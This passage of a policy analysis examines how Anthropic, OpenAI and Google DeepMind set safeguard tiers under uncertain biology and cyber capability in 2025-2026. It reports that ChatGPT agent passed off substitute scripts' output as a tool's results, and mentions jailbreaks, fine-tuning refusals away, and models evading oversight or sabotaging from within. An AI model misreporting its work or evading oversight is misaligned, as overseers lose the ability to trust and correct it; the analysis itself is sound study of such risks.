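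Under version 2.2 of the policy, the first description is more accurate. Anthropic had declared that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which was enough to trigger the default. The model's actual capability was still undetermined, but under the default the tier did not depend on settling it.

One reading favors the second description. The default applied once Anthropic had finished its comprehensive testing and determined that it could not make the showing. The company wrote that it was still evaluating Opus 4, so it might have considered its testing incomplete and adopted ASL-3 voluntarily in the meantime. But it still could not have released the model under ASL-2, because that also depended on the showing. Until it had more evidence, it could use ASL-3, rely on equivalent interim measures or wait.

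The wording has practical consequences. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model required more than ASL-2, and a purely voluntary upgrade would arguably not have triggered that promise. Describing the upgrade as permitted also made the safeguards easier to remove. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold, but a model just under the threshold would meet that condition and still be too close to it for ASL-2 under the policy.

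The clause as written therefore required the upgrade. But it may not have bound Anthropic in May if the company had already chosen ASL-3 after Sonnet 3.7 and would have used it anyway.

### Two changes to the policy before the release

Anthropic amended the policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Opus 4, each time relaxing a requirement that the model was about to make relevant.

The first, version 2.1, took effect on March 31. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that this meant defining both the capability thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was approaching them, before training an ASL-3 model. Version 2.1 removed the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic explained in the changelog that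 dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels and that the old rule added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

This reasoning is plausible. AI R&D-4, for example, required only part of the ASL-3 safeguards, so the levels no longer matched. Version 2.1 also defined the next weapons threshold, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against it. But the company described its work on that threshold as preliminary, and under the original promise, unfinished evaluations could have delayed an ASL-3 model. On its public updates page, Anthropic called the changes minor and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had a rigorous process for making changes, which required the board's approval.

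The second amendment, version 2.2, took effect on May 14, eight days before the release, and concerned theft of the weights by insiders. The ASL-3 Security Standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly from the threats it covered. The new version also excluded every "sophisticated insider", defined as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

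Critics suspected that Anthropic had fitted the standard to the security it already had. They asked why it had changed the standard a week before first using it if its controls met the old version. The definition might cover a large share of the technical staff, and Anthropic did not publish a number. The exclusion could also weaken protection against outsiders, since a criminal group seeking the weights may well start by taking over an employee's account.

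Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it worried that large numbers of people would gain unrestricted access, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would not change that risk much. For AI R&D-4, it worried mainly that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

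The first reason is fairly good for a model like Opus 4, though a stolen copy could spread widely if thieves took it for commercial reasons. The second is weaker, because a model that can replace junior AI researchers would be valuable to a less careful developer, and a thief could give it to one. Neither reason explains the timing, because Anthropic could have made the same arguments in October 2024, when it set out the standard, or after releasing Opus 4 under the existing one.

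If Anthropic had already found before May 14 that it could not clear Opus 4, the older standard would have applied to the weights until then. Anthropic may have met that standard or used interim measures, such as an isolated network. Its public explanation of the amendment did not address this.

Karnofsky's later account gives the critics some support. He wrote that people at Anthropic had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others understood it as a lower bar that did not cover such employees, and he thought the company probably met that bar even without its new limits on outgoing data. He did not link this disagreement to the amendment, but version 2.2 settled it in favor of the lower bar.

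### How much of this the policy caused

The evidence on jailbreaks supports the opposite conclusion. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting researchers to prioritize the classifiers, and believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without a very similar policy. Many of the staff whose help the project needed had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. A published goal, with an executive responsible for it, gave them a reason to cooperate. Partner companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to use the same filters.

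The effect lasted after the release. Anthropic had to write a document explaining why it believed its safeguards were adequate, and Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that writing it exposed weak points. When staff later considered loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues would point out that they would have to justify the change in the document's next update.

He was less positive about security. The policy had led Anthropic to hire and build more, which he welcomed, but it had also concentrated effort on a few prominent measures such as the data limits. He worried that ordinary security work had suffered as a result.

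Karnofsky's testimony has no comparison group, and OpenAI and other developers also built biological safeguards in 2025. Still, he volunteered the failures along with the success, and the October 2024 plans show that Anthropic was building classifiers before it had a model that needed them. By the standard set out earlier, this counts as evidence that the policy was binding before the release.

It is weaker evidence about the default itself. A policy that required ASL-3 only for models proven dangerous would also have given Anthropic a reason to build the safeguards. The default brought forward the date when the company had to use them. Without it, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 and left the finished classifiers unused until it had proof that the model was dangerous. Nine months later it still had no proof. The company might well have turned the classifiers on anyway, as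 its decision after Sonnet 3.7 suggests, but under the default, protection did not depend on that choice.

### The threshold question after the release

Anthropic presented the designation as provisional and said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more alarmed. Obsolete reported that when he discussed whether someone could use the model to synthesize a virus like the one that causes COVID, he told TIME that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

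Anthropic soon shifted its focus to the next tier, ASL-4. It released Opus 4.1, an updated version of the model, in August 2025. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists a group of biology tests headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" first, followed by "additional" automated tests for ASL-3. The ASL-3 safeguards were already running, so another ASL-3 result would have changed little unless Anthropic wanted to remove them.

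By February 2026, Anthropic had neither confirmed the capability nor lifted the safeguards. It had not yet reported the results of its randomized controlled trial, which Karnofsky described as forthcoming.

In the policy rewrite that month, Anthropic committed to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models at a threshold much like CBRN-3 but limited to chemical and biological weapons. It described those protections as a plan it expected to carry out whatever other companies did. Anthropic could therefore keep the classifiers running without ever deciding whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

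## OpenAI's biology designations and its open-weight models, 2025

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI made a similar precautionary designation for ChatGPT agent. Nineteen days later it published the weights of gpt-oss, after concluding that the model was below the same biology threshold. OpenAI could run its stronger safeguards on ChatGPT agent but not on gpt-oss, so the two releases are close to the comparison that would best support the critics' claim.

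### A month's notice

OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI was investing in studies of how well novices perform harmless laboratory tasks with AI help, but it did not intend to wait for the results before adding safeguards.

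OpenAI had already deployed early versions of its High-tier safeguards on many models, including o3, which it still judged to be below High. It said this early use had improved its filters and the work of its human reviewers. By the time it had a model it was unsure about, most of the work was done, so accepting the higher tier would take fairly little extra effort. This fits the critics' claim that such clauses bind only when the safeguards are already built. But OpenAI may also have been planning ahead, since its Preparedness Framework calls for this kind of early work.

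### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17. It belongs to the same family as o3 but can also operate a web browser, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

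OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had been "on the cusp" of High, and that several recent improvements, each of which looked minor by itself, could together take a model over the threshold. This is a good reason for caution when nobody knows where the threshold lies, but it does not show that ChatGPT agent had crossed it.

The tests were inconclusive. On virology troubleshooting, a version of the agent trained not to refuse did no better than earlier models. It had the highest score of the models tested on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert.

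SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, found a clearer difference. The agent was roughly as good as o3 on most tasks but better at finding and combining scattered sources. SecureBio tested both on ten literature-search questions, picked because o3 usually got them wrong. The agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also partly completed a simulated attempt to acquire a pathogen. But when it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

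Seven biosecurity experts who used the agent for three to five hours each thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought novices would still need practical skill and judgment, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They worried more about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Since the High threshold concerns novices, their assessment did not settle whether the agent had reached it.

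OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, mostly contractors trained in scientific and technical fields other than biology. They took hour-long quizzes about producing abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. The average abrin score was 44.7 percent without the agent and 50.5 percent with it, while the average anthrax score was 37.8 percent without it and 36.9 percent with it. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect and did not find one. The participants used a pre-release version of the product rather than the version trained to comply with every request, so a low score with the agent could mean that the model could not help much or that its safeguards worked.

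### The safeguards on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold actionable detail on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier checked all the agent's traffic for biological content and passed anything it flagged to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower model caught 84 percent of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also banned suspicious accounts and paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks.

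The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet given the institute the updated system to retest. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three ways past some of the defenses but none past all of them.

So OpenAI had specified, built and tested its protections against misuse by the time it made the designation. Its security against theft of the weights is harder to assess. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of the system card, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had implemented the controls required for High, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim.

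The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. That may well be right, but OpenAI did not report that the designation had delayed the launch, and the safeguards followed the plan it had announced in June. The designation therefore shows that OpenAI would accept the higher tier under uncertainty when it could meet that tier's requirements, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if it could not meet them.

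### Weights that anyone can download

On August 5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could download the weights, modify them and run them privately. The larger model fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

Most of ChatGPT agent's safeguards would have been useless for the open-weight models. OpenAI cannot screen conversations or ban users when a model runs on somebody else's computer, and securing weights against theft is pointless when the company gives them away. Refusal training carries over to a downloaded copy, but an attacker can train the refusals out. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add protections or revoke access after release.

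If OpenAI had treated gpt-oss as High, it would probably have had to cancel the release or postpone it indefinitely, because nobody had a date for the missing safeguards. In the earlier example, they were six months away. OpenAI's researchers wrote that once small open models reach High, developers will probably need new methods to keep releasing them safely, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

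### Estimating the worst case

OpenAI did more to rule out High capability for gpt-oss than it had reported doing for ChatGPT agent. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b and tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

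OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it to work on biology problems with a web browser, using public datasets and material OpenAI had developed with experts. Early results had shown that the model trailed experts most at debugging protocols, so they created extra exercises for that skill by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet.

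The table compares the results with those OpenAI reported for o3 and ChatGPT agent.

| Test | Expert scores | o3 | ChatGPT agent | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Above | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Above | Above | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between | Between | Between |
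| ProtocolQA | 42% for the median expert; 54% for a strong one | Below both | Below both | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Not reported | Below |

On every test that all three models took, they either all scored above the experts or all scored below them. Those comparisons alone cannot explain why OpenAI treated one model as High and the other two as below High.

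The models' relative performance offers an explanation. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the test of hands-on knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On average, it did about as well as o3 on four tests from SecureBio. ChatGPT agent was somewhat better than o3 at work that required research. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model was further from the threshold and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

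Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker might do better, since their own training data was limited and their tools were simple. An attacker could also put back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. But the model performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model without the same reduction in biology data, which suggested that the filtering had made little difference.

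OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little danger because other developers had already released similar models. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed in SecureBio's assessment. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the study and were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other developers' models for biology, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become.

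This argument concerns the risk a release adds, but High is a level of capability. The researchers gave existing models more consideration than in previous releases because OpenAI could do so little after publishing the weights. They also recognized that if each developer adds only a little to what is already available, a series of releases could reach High without any single one looking like a major step.

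### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI had three outside reviewers examine its method before the release: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol debugging and introduced TroubleshootingBench, a test whose answers were not online.

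METR (2025) says that its review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and that OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because, by its count, this was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI had originally reported 43 percent for o3, just above the median expert, but lowered the score after removing more of the answers that models could look up. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the High assessment because it captured real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information. This was reasonable,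 but the case for keeping models below High then depended heavily on a test whose value the reviewers disputed.

METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first answered that it made a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it chose them. Without those thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss faced the same standard.

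### Cost or capability?

Critics can point out that OpenAI left open whether a model had reached High when it could apply the higher tier's safeguards, but decided nineteen days later that gpt-oss had not reached High, when it could not apply them. OpenAI also relied on a comparison with o3 to release gpt-oss. If the fine-tuned model was no better than o3, and o3 was below High, then gpt-oss was below High too. But OpenAI had decided in April that o3 was below High without explaining why, and in July it described its previous models as being on the cusp. It was cautious about a model that was a small improvement over o3, but not similarly cautious about one that came close to matching o3.

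Capability is still the better explanation on the public evidence. OpenAI ranked the models consistently, with the strongest in the higher tier and the weakest in the lower one. In July, it still described o4-mini as below High in biology, although it could have applied the higher tier to a model on its own servers. Before it was fine-tuned for biology, gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, so OpenAI was not obviously more lenient toward the model it wanted to give away. This evidence is limited because OpenAI had classified o3 and o4-mini in April, before it finished the safeguards, and may not have revisited those classifications.

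OpenAI's internal thresholds would help most to separate the two explanations. If OpenAI set them before either decision, and ChatGPT agent met them while fine-tuned gpt-oss did not, cost need not have played a part. If both models fell short, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution but applied the threshold literally to gpt-oss.

It would also help to compare fine-tuned gpt-oss directly with ChatGPT agent, the only model OpenAI was then treating as High. Wallace and colleagues instead used o3 as their main closed model for comparison. If fine-tuned gpt-oss had matched ChatGPT agent on the same tests with the same tools, putting them in different tiers would be hard to defend. It would also support the critics if OpenAI had later treated a hosted model no stronger than gpt-oss as High. The clearest evidence against them would be an open-weight model that OpenAI finished and then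 withheld because it could not rule out High.

### "Treated as High" through 2026

OpenAI kept the precautionary designation for its later flagship models. In August 2025, it treated the main reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and repeated that it had no definitive evidence. It gave a shorter explanation in November, writing in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it was treating this coding model as High, as it had GPT-5, and would continue to apply the same safeguards.

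OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that July, put all three models in the family at High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI used the same wording for updated versions in August.

The wording became less consistent with GPT-6 Astra. In the summary of the preparedness section in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had determined that Astra "reaches" High in biology. In the detailed discussion, it concluded only that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that further laboratory studies with novices might change this. The summary sounds like a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, but the detailed discussion does not support that finding.

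By then OpenAI had published the scores that it used as indications of High capability:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted the results on three of the four tests as above the threshold. ProtocolQA was still the exception, more than a year after METR had singled it out. OpenAI thought the tests of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting might have become too easy to be useful, and was considering retiring both.

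The result for hands-on knowledge also depends on how OpenAI treated refusals. Astra declined or only partly answered some questions, and OpenAI counted those as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. On a 60-question test, the gap between 63.3 and 90 percent is 16 questions. OpenAI could have learned more by using a version of the model trained not to refuse, as it had with ChatGPT agent. It did use such a version to test Astra against Critical, the next biology threshold, and concluded that the model fell short on all four current tests.

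Similarly, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused all the long questions about creating a biological threat, so the test did not measure what the model knew. Counting refusals as successes is a poor way to find out whether a model needs safeguards, although it is a safe way to decide whether to keep them.

From July 2025 to September 2026, OpenAI did not establish whether its models could give novices the help that defines the High threshold. There is no sign that this uncertainty led it to remove a biology safeguard from a hosted model. The protections for ChatGPT agent went beyond the High threshold, because OpenAI also designed them to stop the model from helping experts make known biological threats.

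OpenAI's safeguards could vary among the models it treated as High. For GPT-5.6, it adapted them to each model's abilities. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts in one test, while the best-performing models refused more than 90 percent. Sol answered 99 percent of the safe prompts correctly.

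The unanswered question of what a model without filters could do for a novice matters more for open-weight models. OpenAI can run filters on a hosted model for years without knowing whether they are necessary. Before it publishes the weights of a model stronger than gpt-oss, it will need to answer that question, and it will no longer be able to rely on the comparison with o3.

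## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI had to decide whether gpt-oss was above or below a single biology threshold. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes the Gemini models, also sets an alert threshold slightly before each of its main capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels (CCLs). The early warning should give the company time to build safeguards before it has a model that may or may not have reached a CCL. It also gives the company an intermediate category for such a model, without treating it as dangerous.

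### What an alert requires

When Google introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test its models often enough to be warned before one reached a CCL. Version 2.0, in force when the Gemini 2.5 models came out, defined the alert threshold as a test result showing that a model might reach a CCL before the next round of tests.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. Under it, an alert can rest on expert judgment as well as test scores. Once a model triggers an alert, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL, analyze the risk, and draw up and apply a response plan. Most plans will center on the same kinds of safeguards that a CCL calls for, such as refusal training, monitoring, account bans and protection of the weights. But the framework doesn't say what a plan must contain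 or set a deadline.

If Google judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This can be sensible, because an alert that every new model triggers is useless. But Google says it sets alerts only "marginally earlier" than CCLs. If a model triggers an alert while far from the CCL, the threshold was set too early, and outsiders have to trust Google's explanation of why.

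Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which cover significant but not severe harm. For misuse, the three lines have different consequences:

| Line the model reaches | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Assess how close the model is to the CCL, then form and apply a response plan |
| TCL (CBRN only) | Build and test safeguards, and judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release |
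| CCL | The same, plus a safety case: a written argument that the safeguards have made the severe risk acceptable |

For a CCL in CBRN or cybersecurity, Google also recommends "Security Level 2+", which is meant to protect the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

### Uncertainty does not trigger the higher tier

Under Anthropic's written default, the model that passed the virology exam moved to the higher tier. At Google, the same result might set off an alert and a closer assessment. Google may release a model if its assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no TCL or CCL, and must meet further conditions if it indicates that the model has reached one. The framework has no rule for a model whose closer assessment is also inconclusive, and Google has not committed to treating such a model as though it had reached one of these levels.

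One threshold, the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, uses the phrase "cannot rule out." A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. This definition builds in some caution about what a capable model might do, but Google must still decide whether the model has the abilities. A model that reaches this TCL gets periodic risk assessments, and its internal use gets extra safeguards only if Google finds the risk unacceptable without them.

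Google may choose the specific safeguards for a CCL after a model reaches it, so they need not exist in advance. When judging the remaining misuse risk, it may consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker protections. This resembles OpenAI's argument for publishing gpt-oss. Google can also accept security below the recommended level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

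The one firm condition left is that Google may not release a model at a CCL externally until what it calls the appropriate governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse thresholds, this does not stop further development or internal use. A company without adequate safeguards would therefore lose sales during the delay but could keep training the next model, so accepting the tier is less burdensome than it was under Anthropic's rule.

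Google makes all of these judgments itself. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the TCLs and the stronger security standard improved the framework, but that the new governance section was thin and external accountability limited. That section does not identify who can refuse a release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's public argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of its own. It found new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope, and warned that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken developers' own safety cases.

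### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for its first cyber uplift level. The current framework defines that level as enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe expected harm. Google found a significant increase in some capabilities but concluded that the model had not reached a critical capability level (CCL) in any domain. It thought a later version might reach the cyber level within months, and said it had accelerated its work on safeguards in response.

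By Google's account, the alert prompted work on safeguards before Google thought a model needed them, as designed. But it is hard for outsiders to verify that a company has accelerated a program.

Outsiders also had to wait for evidence of safety testing, because Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. According to Fortune (2025), a spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming, but a week later Google still had not published a card. It later published a six-page card, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the safety information in it "meager". Google denied that it had broken its commitments and promised a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was widely available.

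In August, British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" over the delay. They objected that the card had no substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those AI companies had made in Seoul, and that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

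The dispute was about disclosure, not about whether Google had responded to the cyber alert, but disclosure affects how much an alert can achieve. If the public learns of an alert only after a model is in use, nobody outside the company can question the response plan before release, or object if the company finds the model comfortably below the CCL. Internal notice helps the engineers who build safeguards, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to reject a weak argument.

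### Deep Think

The next alert concerned weapons and involved Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Its model card is dated August 1, 2025, fifteen days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Google carried out a full safety review because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. The review found that Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1.

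The Decoder said this meant the model could know enough to significantly help poorly resourced people develop such weapons. That better describes the CCL than the alert. An alert means that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment, so Google could report one without finding that Deep Think had the dangerous capability.

Google relied on safeguards, however, rather than on the model being harmless. Deep Think was among the releases that led Stein-Perlman to observe that month that companies were now depending on safeguards in biology. In practice, Google and OpenAI both responded to similar doubts by releasing their models with protections and leaving the capability question open.

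OpenAI said publicly that it was treating ChatGPT agent as High, so critics could ask whether it had the security that High requires. An alert at Google doesn't trigger a fixed set of safeguards, so critics have less to check. Deep Think is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty led Google to accept a higher tier. It shows that Google would add protection under uncertainty without making the safety case that a CCL requires.

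### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

In November 2025, three and a half months after the Deep Think alert, Google returned to a firmer conclusion, reporting that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, it then relied on that result for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which was less capable and so unlikely to reach a CCL either.

If the critics are right and Google already had biology safeguards in use, we would expect it to have accepted the higher tier for Gemini 3 Pro, but it argued for the lower one. This counts somewhat against the critics' claim, but less than the same decision by Anthropic would have, because Google had no default to satisfy and could keep its safeguards running at the alert stage without calling the model dangerous. Finding that the model was below the CCL also meant that Google did not have to make a safety case.

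Cybersecurity stayed at the alert stage. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a policy-tracking site, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in February 2026 but not the CCL, and that Google kept its mitigations active. That was about eight months after Google last updated the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model line can evidently spend a long time near a CCL that Google once thought a successor might reach within months. Progress may have been slower than Google feared, or the last stretch before the CCL may be harder to test.

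Google apparently strengthened the safeguards on its Gemini Flash models before it believed they needed the higher tier. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies mitigations before models reach CCLs, as part of its normal development. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quoted the company as saying that Gemini 3.6 Flash had enhanced protections against CBRN and cyber misuse. The next model in the line, Gemini 3.7 Flash, still did not reach any TCL or CCL, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card.

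This is the best evidence in Google's favor. The protections were in use more than two months before Google announced its next flagship, Argon, on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google may have built them because of the earlier alerts, because it knew what Argon could do, or because attackers were already misusing its models. Whatever the reason, Google did not have to find that a model was dangerous before putting them in place.

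Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that trusted cyber defenders received Argon first, without the usual cyber guardrails. Everyone else got access two weeks later, on October 13. The model card has the same date, a clear improvement on the timing of Gemini 2.5 Pro's card. The two-week gap could reflect a safety restriction that cost Google some business, or a plan to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. The framework allows small, low-risk releases to trusted testers before a full capability assessment, so the staged release does not by itself show that an alert or a CCL delayed Argon's wider release.

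Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the TCL and CCL for CBRN weapons and the CCL for cyberattacks. It also covers how well the safeguards in those areas withstand jailbreaks. Because these safeguards were already in place, a precautionary designation in either area would have required little more for release than the safety case. Argon's misuse results are therefore a poor test of whether Google would accept a higher tier before it had built the safeguards for it.

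AI research is a better test because the recommended security is more demanding. Google recommends Security Level 3 at the first CCL for machine learning research, which may include controls that stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own. It recommends Level 4 for full automation of a research team's work. In the Argon report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The model was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

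That finding may well be right, and Google is unusually well placed to measure its own researchers' progress. But the first CCL applies only once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" enough to raise the rate of progress substantially above its historical level, which a company can confirm only after it has happened. Any advance warning therefore has to come from the alert threshold, and Google holds most of the evidence on whether that threshold has been reached.

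### Does the alert make readiness matter less?

In the earlier example with invented costs, suppose an alert gives four months' notice to the developer that needs six months to build its safeguards. Even if the developer starts at once, the safeguards will still be two months from finished when the ambiguous model arrives. Accepting the tier will cost about 41 instead of 120, but arguing will still cost only 10. The alert shortens the delay but doesn't change the decision unless the notice covers almost the whole building time.

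Google's alerts have sometimes given much more time than that. The cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro came more than a year before Argon. But an alert threshold set just below a CCL does not guarantee a long interval, and if one model is much more capable than the last, it could reach both the alert threshold and the CCL in the same assessment.

An alert may also make it easier to argue that a model is still below the CCL. A company that says its model has reached an early warning and has extra safeguards looks careful, so it loses less credibility by making that argument. If this halves the loss from arguing, to 5, the developer in the example does better to argue when its safeguards are at least about five days away, rather than twelve.

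There is no clear public case of Google keeping a model at the alert stage because the CCL safeguards were missing. Google's framework would allow it, though, because no rule moves a model to the higher tier when the evidence stays ambiguous. The alerts make it more likely that safeguards will be ready, but formally moving a model up still depends more on whether they are ready than it would under a written default. Google could change that by committing to treat a model past the alert threshold as having reached the CCL unless it can publish evidence that the model is below it.

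## GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards OpenAI said it did not need, February 2026

A tier usually contains several safeguards, and a developer may have finished some and barely started others. OpenAI was in that position on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and works through long computer tasks with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the company switched on safeguards against misuse by customers. The same tier also calls for safeguards against a model that misbehaves inside OpenAI, which the company said GPT-5.3-Codex did not need.

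### Why OpenAI could not rule out High

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out.

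OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three. The table compares it with its predecessor, which OpenAI had classified below High. The last three rows come from Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version.

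| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Breaking into web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| Multi-step attacks on a simulated network (Cyber Range) | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
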